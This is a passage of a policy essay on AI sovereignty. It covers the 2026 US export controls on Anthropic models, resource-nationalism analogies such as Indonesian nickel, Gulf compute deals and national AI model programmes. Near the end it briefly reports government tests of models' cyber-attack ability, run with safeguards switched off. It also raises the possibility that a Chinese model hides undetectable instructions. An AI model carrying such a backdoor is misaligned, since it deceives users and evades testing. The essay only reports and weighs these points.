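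On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organisations were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure, so a French engineer at an approved American utility could use Mythos 5 but a French utility could not. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

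That same day OpenAI confirmed that it would release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI had not planned any limits until the White House asked for them, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such vetting to become "the long-term default". The OpenAI case weakens the theory that the government was only retaliating against Anthropic. It also suggests that Washington can restrict a model without issuing an order.

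Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models in a letter dated 30 June, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and did not have to, S&P Global reported. In early August the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for releasing frontier models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Foreign governments have no public criteria for judging when they might lose access.

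### The legal argument over access

Commerce's authority to do this is doubtful. Export controls cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, which has usually meant handing over something like source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights or code, only its answers.

Commerce could argue that access to a model's answers gradually gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of them, a process called distillation. But a skilled programmer can also work out much of a program's source code from the finished software, and the regulations do not treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

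Commerce had also justified an order that covered every foreigner by citing a provision on military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls that use unprecedented. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

The weakness of the legal case did little to help users abroad. Anthropic complied the same evening, and an American customer with employees in Canada filed the first lawsuit on 23 June, a week before Commerce backed down. Winning even a strong claim would probably have taken longer than the suspension lasted.

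### Reactions abroad, and China's equivalent power

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that others called for more technological sovereignty. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers. These were early reactions, and customers who look for a new supplier do not always switch.

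Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagreed with the European alarm, arguing in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the incident as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about Washington's motives, since Americans lost the models too. But a hospital in Lyon needs a backup even if nobody meant to cut off its model.

Some countries may turn to Chinese models instead, a risk that the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also describes. They would then depend on Beijing, which has similar powers. In August 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added content-recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence. It could do the same to future AI models, for example if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese targets. Countries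 could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind newer ones.

### Encryption and satellite navigation

Woodward and Rogoyski examine what happened in two earlier cases when a state restricted a technology that others relied on. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and limited its export. Researchers had published the methods, programmers shared the code, and American companies complained about lost sales. By 2000 the government had largely dropped the restrictions.

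Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) similarly argue that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading. The encryption case fits open-weight models well, because anyone can copy them, but it fits Fable 5 badly, because foreign users had no weights to copy when Anthropic switched the model off. Woodward and Rogoyski add that controls can do harm for months or years before they fail.

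Satellite navigation is a closer match. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. It never cut off its European allies, but the possibility led Europe to build Galileo, while Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI would be even less credible, because a private company controls the service and has duties to its shareholders as well as its government.

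Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, should give middle powers only limited hope for sovereign AI. EU ministers approved its funding in 2002, and it began offering services in 2016. It was still useful after 14 years because calculating a position on a map had not become harder, but an AI model that took that long to build would be obsolete. Galileo also gave Europe a backup to GPS without replacing it, and most phones now combine signals from several systems.

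### How often Washington can afford to do this

Frequent restrictions can push buyers permanently towards other suppliers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* lists night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption among the American industries where this has happened. For example, after Congress moved commercial satellites under munitions rules in 1999, a European manufacturer began advertising satellites without the restricted American parts.

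A single short suspension has a smaller effect, but it can still change what customers do. Suppose a bank loses $2 million for each day without its main model, and a tested backup would prevent $1.5 million of that loss. Over an 18-day suspension, the backup would save $27 million. At $3 million a year, it is worth buying if the bank expects an interruption of that length at least once every nine years. Before June 2026 few banks would have thought that likely, but now some will. Most of the bank's spending would stay with its main supplier, so a cut-off is likely to lead first to more backups and only a small loss of American sales.

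American companies earn a growing share of their income abroad, so they have a strong reason to resist cut-offs. Rozenshtein thinks the government also wanted to settle the June dispute quickly, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. But the Commerce Department does not lose the revenue when it cuts off a model. Anthropic lost sales, and some of its customers could have moved to OpenAI, which is also American. Commercial interest therefore protects better against a long ban on every leading American model than against a short ban on one.

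Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to ask for the kind of guarantees they seek in energy and defence supply, including published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. These would help most in a dispute like June's, in which allies had no part. Governments would need them most in a direct confrontation with Washington, but the guarantees would help less then.

### Compared with an oil embargo

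When Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands in October 1973, the oil companies sent more Arab oil to other countries and redirected oil from Iran, Nigeria and elsewhere to the two targets. This spread the shortage fairly evenly among importers. Total supply to the non-communist world fell by less than a tenth, but the price roughly quadrupled. The higher price more than made up for the producers' lost sales, whereas a ban on foreign access to AI models does not make up for lost sales in this way.

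Oil importers can also use their stocks. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold at least 90 days' worth of net imports, enough to cover an interruption five times as long as the one in June 2026. Users of an AI model can't store its future answers, so if they lose access they have to find another model that day, then test it and adapt their software to it.

Anthropic's older models and GPT-5.5 were still available in June, which softened the loss of Fable 5. But nearly all the alternatives came from companies under American or Chinese law, whereas the replacement oil in 1973 came from many countries. Some were also weaker. In July 2026 British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the leading American models completed 28.5. A country that had to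 fall back on Kimi K3 would have had a weaker tool for finding holes in its own defences, while attackers might still have had the better models.

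## Trading market access, energy and minerals for domestic capacity

A government can also admit a foreign company on conditions. It might require a mining company to build a smelter in return for the right to dig, or a cloud company to train local engineers in return for electricity. Most states that cannot run an industry alone but do not want to leave it to foreigners choose some version of this.

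Conditions work like a tax that the company pays in kind. Taxes and conditions together can't cost the company more than the site is worth to it above its next-best location. If that is $300 million, a government that takes a free stake worth $200 million can ask for only $100 million more in training, local suppliers and other conditions. A long list of conditions therefore tends to shrink to the cheap ones, either in the negotiations or afterwards, when nobody enforces the rest.

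### How conditions fail

A state's return on its shares in a venture depends on the profit the venture declares, which the foreign partner can often influence. Suppose a smelter costs $900 million a year to run and makes metal worth $1 billion. If it sells the metal to its foreign parent company for $920 million, its profit falls from $100 million to $20 million, and a 20% state share earns $4 million instead of $20 million. The other $80 million of profit appears in the parent's accounts abroad. A board seat helps the state only if its director knows enough about metal prices to object to the low price.

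Rules on local hiring and buying fail when local firms cannot yet do the work. Brazil required oil companies to buy a large part of their equipment in the country, and after years of late and expensive deliveries it roughly halved the requirements in 2017. Companies can also meet such rules without building local capacity, by filling hiring quotas with low-paid jobs or importing through a locally owned firm.

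Rules requiring domestic processing fail when buyers can get the raw material elsewhere. Indonesia banned exports of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, in 2014, when it had less than 5% of the world's reserves. Buyers turned to other countries, and Indonesia's exports of products containing bauxite fell 33% in value, according to *Indonesia's Nickel Boom* (2026), a case study from SOAS University of London.

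Technology transfer is the hardest condition to check, since an official can count smelters and employees but not what the employees have learned. Oil companies kept their research promises to Norway because they wanted the next licence. A government with only one mine or one data centre to offer cannot threaten to withhold the next one.

### Indonesia's nickel export ban

Indonesia has more than 40% of the world's reserves of nickel, a metal used in stainless steel and some car batteries. A 2009 law required mining companies to process their ore in the country, and in January 2014 the government banned exports of raw ore. Indonesia had too few smelters to process the ore, so production dropped. In 2017 the government let companies export some low-grade ore if they promised to build smelters within five years. It then restored the full ban on 1 January 2020, two years early.

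Export earnings more than quadrupled in five years, according to figures in *Indonesia’s Nickel Export Ban* (Wardana, 2026), a presentation by a trade researcher at Adelaide University.

| Exports | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel ore | $1.1 billion | About 0 | About 0 |
| Ferro-nickel, for steelmaking | $2.6 billion | $13.6 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Nickel matte, a part-refined metal | $0.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
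| Other part-processed nickel | None listed | $2.7 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Total | $4.5 billion | $20.1 billion | $21.2 billion |

The number of nickel smelters in Indonesia rose from 2 to more than 44, and refined nickel output rose from roughly 0.4 million tonnes in 2019 to about 1.5 million in 2024. *Beyond Nickel*, by Panourgias and Jiang, puts the 2024 output at 43% of the world total. SOAS gives a figure of more than 60%, but that is probably Indonesia's share of mined nickel.

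Indonesia could force the smelters to move because it supplied so much of the ore. Within three trading days of the August 2019 announcement, the nickel price had risen 16% more than Panourgias and Jiang would have predicted from the dollar and the prices of other metals. Chinese steelmakers built smelters in Indonesia rather than pay more for scarcer ore from other countries.

Panourgias and Jiang also tried to estimate how much investment the ban caused. They combined 21 other developing countries into a "synthetic Indonesia" with a similar investment record before the ban. From 2020 to 2022, Indonesia attracted about 95 times as much investment in nickel processing and related products as the synthetic one, a multiple inflated partly by how little the other countries attracted. A gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in eleven, and the effect was not statistically significant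 over the longer period to 2024. The price reaction is better evidence that the ban mattered.

### Who gained from the smelters

Chinese companies own most of the smelters. C4ADS (2025), an American non-profit that investigates corporate networks, traced the owners of 19 refineries with over 90% of Indonesia's capacity in 2023. Formally, 33 companies owned the industry, but Chinese shareholders controlled more than 75% of the capacity, sometimes through holding companies in places such as Singapore. Indonesian shareholders had about 13%.

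Suppose the smelters made $3 billion in profit on their $21 billion of exports. Indonesian owners would receive about $390 million of it. Indonesia's normal 22% tax on company profits would bring the state another $660 million, but most of the foreign-owned plants have tax exemptions that can last 20 years. SOAS reports that tax revenue from nickel processing has risen tenfold, though that is compared with a time when the country had hardly any smelters.

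The ban also moved money from Indonesian miners to the smelters, because miners who could not sell abroad had to accept a lower price at home. If ore sells for $60 a tonne abroad and $35 in Indonesia, the smelter gains $25 on each tonne, and about $19 of that goes to Chinese owners. This transfer is a subsidy, though Indonesian officials may have thought it a fair price for getting the industry started.

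Workers gained from the policy, which Camba (2024) credits with creating hundreds of thousands of jobs and passing higher-value skills from Chinese workers to Indonesian ones. But Wardana puts Indonesian workers' wages at 3 to 7 million rupiah a month (roughly $200 to $450) and Chinese supervisors' at more than 25 million, which suggests that many of the better jobs are still out of reach for Indonesians.

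The policy has done less for the industries that were supposed to grow up around the smelters. *Nickel, Steel and Cars* (2025), a World Bank paper by Kee and Xie, finds that in industries that use steel, such as carmaking, the share of export value created inside Indonesia rose by 5.6% relative to other industries between 2011 and 2020. But cheap metal also drew in smaller, less productive firms, and manufacturers still relied heavily on imported steel when the researchers visited in April 2025. *Indonesia builds integrated nickel downstreaming industry* (2026), from the state agency Antara News, describes a complete domestic supply chain for electric car batteries. Even if that is right, nearly half of the world's electric cars now use batteries that contain no nickel.

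### The costs, and the trade dispute

Most of the smelters run on coal power. Estimates of their 2023 emissions range from about 15 million tonnes of greenhouse gases for the major producers (Wardana) to 170 million tonnes for all nickel smelting (SOAS). Making a tonne of nickel this way releases very roughly 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so producing 1.4 million tonnes would release over 80 million tonnes. Neither published estimate is close to that, and the lower one probably leaves out most of the industry.

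The harm to people nearby is easier to count. Wardana lists 107 deaths in smelter accidents from 2019 to 2025, including 21 workers killed by one furnace explosion in December 2023. In Bahodopi, the district around the largest nickel complex, cases of respiratory infection rose from 13,000 to 55,500 in about a year.

The EU, whose steelmakers wanted the ore, took Indonesia to the World Trade Organization in November 2019, before the full ban began. By the time a panel ruled in 2022 that the ban broke the rules against restricting exports, the smelters were already running. Indonesia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because it lacks members, so the ruling never became binding. The EU says it offered a substitute procedure and Indonesia didn't take it up (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026*).

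Washington got further by bargaining. Under a trade deal signed in February 2026, Indonesia is to lift its restrictions on exports to the United States of "all industrial commodities, including critical minerals", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same week, the energy minister, Bahlil Lahadalia, told reporters that "we are not opening exports of raw minerals", APSN (2026) reported. A colleague said the clause covers only minerals that have already had secondary processing, according to Petromindo's *Indonesia rules out raw mineral exports as US seeks smelter curbs*. If the Indonesian reading prevails, the ban on raw mineral exports survives. The agreement also exempts American companies from Indonesia's local-content rules, a concession that Indonesia would find harder to interpret narrowly.

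The ban drew in more smelters than the market needed. Nickel fell to $15,510 a tonne on 2 October 2026, its lowest price so far that year, and the government is considering a halt to new plants that make part-processed nickel (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia mulls nickel smelter moratorium as global supply swells*).

Other countries have copied the policy, including Zimbabwe and Namibia with lithium. Panourgias and Jiang think Indonesia needed a dominant share of supply, a policy that investors believed would last, adequate infrastructure, and a foreign investor rich enough to build the power plants and ports. They found that none of the four imitators they scored had all of these.

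### Chile's lithium partnership

Chile got a majority stake in a lithium business by negotiating before a lease ran out. SQM, a private company, extracts lithium from brine under the Atacama salt flat on a state lease that was due to expire in 2030. After that, SQM would have had no right to the brine and the state would have had no experienced operator for the mine, so both had a reason to settle early.

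Chile's president at the time, Gabriel Boric, announced in April 2023 that the state would take a majority in strategic lithium projects. Codelco, the state copper company, signed an agreement with SQM in May 2024, and their joint venture began work at the end of 2025 with the right to produce until 2060. Codelco owns 50% plus one share, often rounded up to 51%. SQM runs the business until the end of 2030, when Codelco takes over. The state is to receive about 70% of the operating margin on the extra lithium produced before 2031, through taxes, lease payments and Codelco's dividends. From 2031 it is to receive about 85%.

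Codelco knows copper but has never produced lithium on this scale, so the five years under SQM's management give it time to learn. The contract sets the handover date, much as Statoil's arrangement with Mobil did. Critics objected that Codelco had negotiated with SQM alone instead of holding an auction, and a competing bidder might have offered more. But an auction would probably have put a less experienced operator in charge of the brine for a few years, and poor management would reduce the state's income.

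The risk now is that Codelco, which has heavy debts and has struggled to maintain its copper output, will be a poor operator in 2031, and the contract cannot prevent that.

### Compute in the Gulf

For a mine or a data centre, it helps to ask who owns it, who operates it, who learns from it and who can switch it off. In Indonesia, Chinese companies own and mostly operate the nickel smelters, but the government can still limit their ore supply. It cut nickel mining quotas from 379 million tonnes in 2025 to about 260 to 270 million in 2026, according to Reuters' *Indonesian nickel miner group says 2026 production quota additions to be granted selectively* (2026).

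The United Arab Emirates has no equivalent hold over the 5-gigawatt AI campus it announced with the United States in May 2025. Under the terms reported at the time, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. In return, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, align its technology rules with American ones and stop chips from reaching China. G42 had already begun removing Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

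In a mining deal, the host country sets conditions for the company. In the Emirates' AI deal, the chip supplier's government set most of the conditions, and the Emirates also paid for the chips. Their one-fifth share is a right to buy, whereas a host that offers a fast grid connection might ask for a free share of capacity in return.

The chips have also arrived more slowly than the headline suggested. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equivalent to nearly 90,000 H100s, or about a twentieth of what OpenAI had at the end of that year. That is still more than 20 times the number of chips SK Telecom used to train A.X K1, so the UAE could train a respectable national model on its own hardware.

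Saudi Arabia accepted similar terms. Its sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025 to run data centres and develop models, and Humain received permission for 35,000 chips on the same day as G42. It has agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom for Elon Musk's xAI, in which it invested $3 billion in February 2026. The Saudi state owns Humain outright, a stronger position than Indonesia had with its smelters, but Humain still needs US approval to get new chips.

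### The war with Iran

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. The attacks cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water did further damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Later that month Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 American technology companies whose operations in the region they considered legitimate targets. Amazon's cloud service there was still impaired in September.

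Six people told Reuters that the Emirati government was revising its plan for a single 10-square-mile AI campus (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The likely replacement is a network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and, for military data, rooms inside mountains. The $30 billion first phase is expected to go ahead on the original site, with its first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and G42 says construction is on schedule.

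War risk could cancel much of what the Gulf offers investors. Finishing construction a year sooner is worth about $550 million on the $10 billion American site that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled. If the same site were in the Gulf and faced a 1% chance of total destruction each year, the expected loss from war would be about $600 million, assuming the site's value falls steadily to zero over 12 years. That would outweigh the benefit of building a year faster, even before counting the cost of air defences.

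Companies have not left. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) quotes speakers at a June forum who said that large firms "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. It appeared in an Abu Dhabi newspaper three months before news of the redesign, so it is better evidence of confidence than of plans. Meanwhile, Gulf investors are putting more money into data centres abroad. *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, lists a €40 billion Emirati investment package in Germany that includes about a gigawatt of data centres. The Emirati fund MGX is also helping to expand a French campus, where the French developer Mistral will get priority access to the chips. France has therefore secured the kind of condition from a Gulf investor that Gulf states have struggled to get from Washington.

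AGSI adds that American limits on whom the Gulf data centres may serve make European customers especially valuable. Brookings worries that the United States could itself come to depend on Gulf hosts, which might use this as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. For that to happen, the Gulf would have to host a much larger share of American computing than it does now.

### OpenAI's country partnerships

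OpenAI for Countries, a programme launched in May 2025, offers governments help building data centres, versions of ChatGPT adapted to their language and public services, and money for local start-ups. Partner countries were also to invest in OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States, an arrangement similar to the Emirati promise of matching investment.

Countries receive very different things from these deals. Estonia bought ChatGPT accounts for its secondary schools, with some teacher training included. Norway's deal, announced in July 2025, was for a data centre near Narvik that the Norwegian industrial group Aker and the British company Nscale would own in equal shares. OpenAI would be a customer, and Norwegian researchers and start-ups would have priority access to some of the capacity. On paper this was a good deal for Norway, since a local company would own half the site and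 could find another tenant if OpenAI left. The British project, by contrast, had produced little by the time OpenAI shelved it.

In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP agreed to offer OpenAI's models to German public agencies through an SAP subsidiary, using Microsoft technology in German data centres. Germans would run the service, but OpenAI would still own the models.

| Deal | Who owns it | Who operates it | Who learns | Who can switch it off |
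|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian nickel smelters | Mostly Chinese companies | Mostly Chinese companies | Indonesian workers, largely in lower-paid jobs | Indonesia, by withholding ore |
| Chilean lithium | Codelco, by one share | SQM to 2030, then Codelco | Codelco | Chile, which owns the lithium |
| Emirati campus | G42 and American companies | G42 with American companies | G42's engineers | Washington and the American operators; Iran could damage it |
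| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Humain, with American partners | Humain's staff | Washington, by refusing new chips |
| OpenAI's German service | SAP (service), OpenAI (models) | An SAP subsidiary | SAP's engineers | OpenAI, Microsoft or Washington |

In the two mining deals, the host keeps final control because the plants are useless without the ore and brine in its territory. A data centre needs the host's electricity in the same way, but if the host's own hospitals and ministries used the site, cutting the power would cut off their access too.

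### Data as a bargaining term

A government can also bargain with access to data. The bluntest method is localisation, which requires certain data to stay on servers inside the country. *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) describes how China, India and the Emirates have used such rules to make cloud companies build locally or give up the market. In 2018, India told payment companies to store Indian payment records only in India. Its central bank barred Mastercard from taking new customers in July 2021 for failing to comply, and lifted the ban eleven months later, after the company complied.

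That worked because India is a market few card companies can afford to lose. Heyes warns that the same rule can deter investment altogether in smaller countries, because large cloud companies save money by spreading work across a few big sites. Where localisation succeeds, it brings buildings and some jobs, but the cloud company's home government may still be able to access the data.

Trade deals are also narrowing this option. In a July 2025 framework with the United States, Indonesia agreed to let personal data move there. The final agreement commits Indonesia to removing barriers to digital trade more generally.

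At least once, a country has gained more by sharing health data than countries have gained through localisation. In January 2021 Israel agreed to give Pfizer weekly statistics on its vaccination campaign, drawn from the digital records of its health insurers, and Pfizer kept it well supplied with vaccine. By the end of March more than half of Israelis had received two doses, compared with roughly one in twenty people in the EU. Israel is small and reportedly paid a high price per dose, so the data does not fully explain its supply. But Israel could offer a whole country's results within weeks, which Pfizer wanted at the time and could not easily get elsewhere.

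In 2015 a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients in return for free use of an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. The data regulator found in 2017 that the trust had broken the law, and in 2021 Google decided to withdraw the app. The trust had learned little about building such software and could not keep the app running without Google.

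UK Biobank, a medical charity that holds samples and records from 500,000 volunteers, made a better bargain. From 2018, a group of drug companies led by Regeneron paid to read part of every volunteer's genetic code. The companies had exclusive use of the results for up to about a year before other approved researchers could use them. Because many people can use the same data at once, the charity could sell early access without permanently giving anything up. A government could offer an AI company similar terms for its health records, and ask for computing time or a copy of the resulting model instead of cash.

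Sharing language data has brought less in return. About 40 Icelandic volunteers helped train GPT-4, and OpenAI's models improved at Icelandic, but OpenAI owns those models and decides how long to offer them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, refused to hand its recordings to outside companies. It asked speakers to read phrases aloud, collected over 300 hours of speech in about ten days, and used the recordings to build its own speech-recognition system, which it says gets about 92% of words right. Te Hiku trained that system on far fewer chips than a large language model needs, so the method is better suited to narrow tools such as transcription than to building a rival to GPT-4.

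## Building compute, data and models at home or in a shared pool

A broadcaster can build a speech tool with a handful of chips, but a general-purpose model takes thousands. Since 2024, several middle powers have begun to pay for them. Oil states already owned their oil when they founded national companies, but these governments have to buy their main input, AI chips, from American firms.

### What national programmes have spent and produced

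South Korea runs its programme as a contest. In June 2025 its science ministry set out to find a Korean model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's best. It chose five teams and has since cut them to LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. Renting chips for these three in the second half of 2026 will cost about 120 billion won ($89 million), according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*.

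The finalists are far from the target. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several hard tests into one score. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reported in August that Upstage had scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, according to Artificial Analysis. Another Korean company, Motif Technologies, had scored 47, but the ministry eliminated it, saying its model was less useful in practice.

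In October the government announced a second, much larger project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a plan to invest 4.7 trillion won in return for shares. Of that, 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. Companies would have to match the money. The project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said the contestants had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling the country's resources. Even if each new chip did the work of ten H100s, the 10,000 would equal only about 6% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

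Koreans disagree about whether the first project still has a purpose. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says many industries need cheap, specialised models more than huge ones, and the first services built on the contestants' models will launch on 15 December (The Korea Herald, 2026, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*). Lee Seong-yeob, a business professor, told Lee (2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*) that if the frontier project succeeds, companies and public agencies will probably use its model instead. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon criticised the ministry's explanation that the world had changed, pointing out that American and Chinese models were already improving when it set the 95% target (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

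Japan has put its money into AI for robots. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda lead Noetra, a company with 44 investors. Government support could reach 1 trillion yen (roughly $6 billion), according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. Noetra plans to start running a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips in June 2028 and to build a model that understands physical space by fiscal 2030, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the cluster will leave Noetra exposed to American jurisdiction. But Japan does control decades of data from its factory floors, which foreign developers cannot easily collect.

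The European Union is buying computing power and leaving the models to others. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", four with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that each would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre in the EU today. The headline budget is €30 billion, two-thirds of it private.

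That budget may be too small for the plan. It comes to €50,000 (about $58,000) per chip for the minimum of 600,000 chips, while Korea has budgeted about $290,000 per chip. The Korean figure probably also covers buildings, power and several years of operation. If it is closer to the full cost, €30 billion would pay for about 120,000 chips, a fifth of the planned minimum.

India subsidises access to chips. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, and by late 2025 start-ups and researchers could rent more than 38,000 chips at well below market prices. The start-up Sarvam AI used the scheme to train models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which it presented in February 2026. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

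The French state has mostly backed a private company, Mistral. Mistral trained its late-2025 flagship, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 Nvidia chips and published the weights, describing the model as on par with the best open-weight models of the time. It has since borrowed to build its own data centre, and now sells computing capacity and hosts other developers' models. Brookings sees this shift, along with Mistral's reliance on Nvidia hardware and Microsoft financing, as a sign of how hard it is for one European company to support itself by selling models.

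Switzerland spent the least. Its two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and published the weights, training data and code. The team estimated that the larger model would take about 90 days to train on 4,096 chips, which would cost about $22 million at a rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip. Apertus performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 3, which had come out 17 months earlier.

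| Programme | Public money | Chips | Models by late 2026 | Distance from the best systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, contest | $89 million for half a year's chip rental | 1,000 for each of two finalists in 2027 | Three finalists | 31 to 37 points, against 65 |
| South Korea, frontier project | $3.5 billion | 10,000 | None; starts in March 2027 | Aims to compete with Chinese open-weight models |
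| Japan, Noetra | Up to about $6 billion | 27,500 from June 2028 | In development | Too early to measure |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | At least 600,000 planned | None; computing only | Not applicable |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion | More than 38,000, shared | Sarvam's two models, among others | Far smaller than the leaders |
| France, Mistral | Mostly private money | 3,000 for its late-2025 flagship | A full range, many open | Level with open-weight rivals at launch |
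| Switzerland, Apertus | Tens of millions of dollars or less for the main run | 4,096 | Two, fully open | About a year and a half at launch |

### Why an older model is cheap and the newest is not

Apertus was cheap because it aimed at a level of capability that others had already reached. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a frontier model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, but the cost of reaching any fixed level falls as chips improve and researchers publish better methods. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of running a model to get a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of training a model to a fixed standard has probably fallen more slowly.

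Suppose the newest model costs $1 billion to train in year 0, this cost triples every year, and the cost of matching any existing model falls by two-thirds every year. A country spends $1 billion every year.

| Year | Cost of the newest model | Cost of matching the year-0 model | How far behind $1 billion leaves the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | Level |
| 1 | $3 billion | $333 million | 6 months |
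| 2 | $9 billion | $111 million | 12 months |
| 3 | $27 billion | $37 million | 18 months |

Under these assumptions, a country that accepts being a year behind pays one-ninth as much as the leader, because last year's model cost a third as much as this year's and the cost of matching it has since fallen by two-thirds. On a fixed budget, the country's model would improve every year but fall another six months behind. To stay one year behind, the country would have to triple its budget annually. Real progress is less smooth than this, and a follower can save money by training on a leading model's answers.

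The country could also download a model for free. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Under the same assumptions, matching a model three months behind would cost a government 58% of what the leading laboratory spent training its newest one. No middle power is close to spending that much, so the case for a national model has to rest on something other than general quality, such as serving a neglected language, using secret data or insuring against the downloads stopping.

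The free models are weaker at hacking and at defending against it. In October 2026, Epoch AI put their lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack 41 recent flaws in widely used browser software, it never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them.

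### Build everything, keep a fallback, or buy

A country that made its own chips and trained its own frontier models would be safe from an American export order. Bae argues that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could grow far wider, which is a good reason to try. But almost no country could do both, and even China still wants Nvidia's chips. Korea's frontier project would at best produce a frontier-class model, which would still run on American hardware.

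Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*, a blog essay, argues for a modest domestic AI fallback. Its author once worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money. The essay's main precedent is South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against building a large steel mill because the country had no iron ore and Japan's mills were better. South Korea built it anyway, and by 1985 its owner, POSCO, made steel more cheaply than Japan's Nippon Steel.

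On this view, a country partly creates its own comparative advantage, and a state-backed laboratory should extend the best open models and stand ready in case access to American AI fails. Open models may not always be available to download, according to the essay. Alibaba has kept the latest models in its Qwen series closed. A Chinese model might also contain hidden instructions that no test can yet reliably find.

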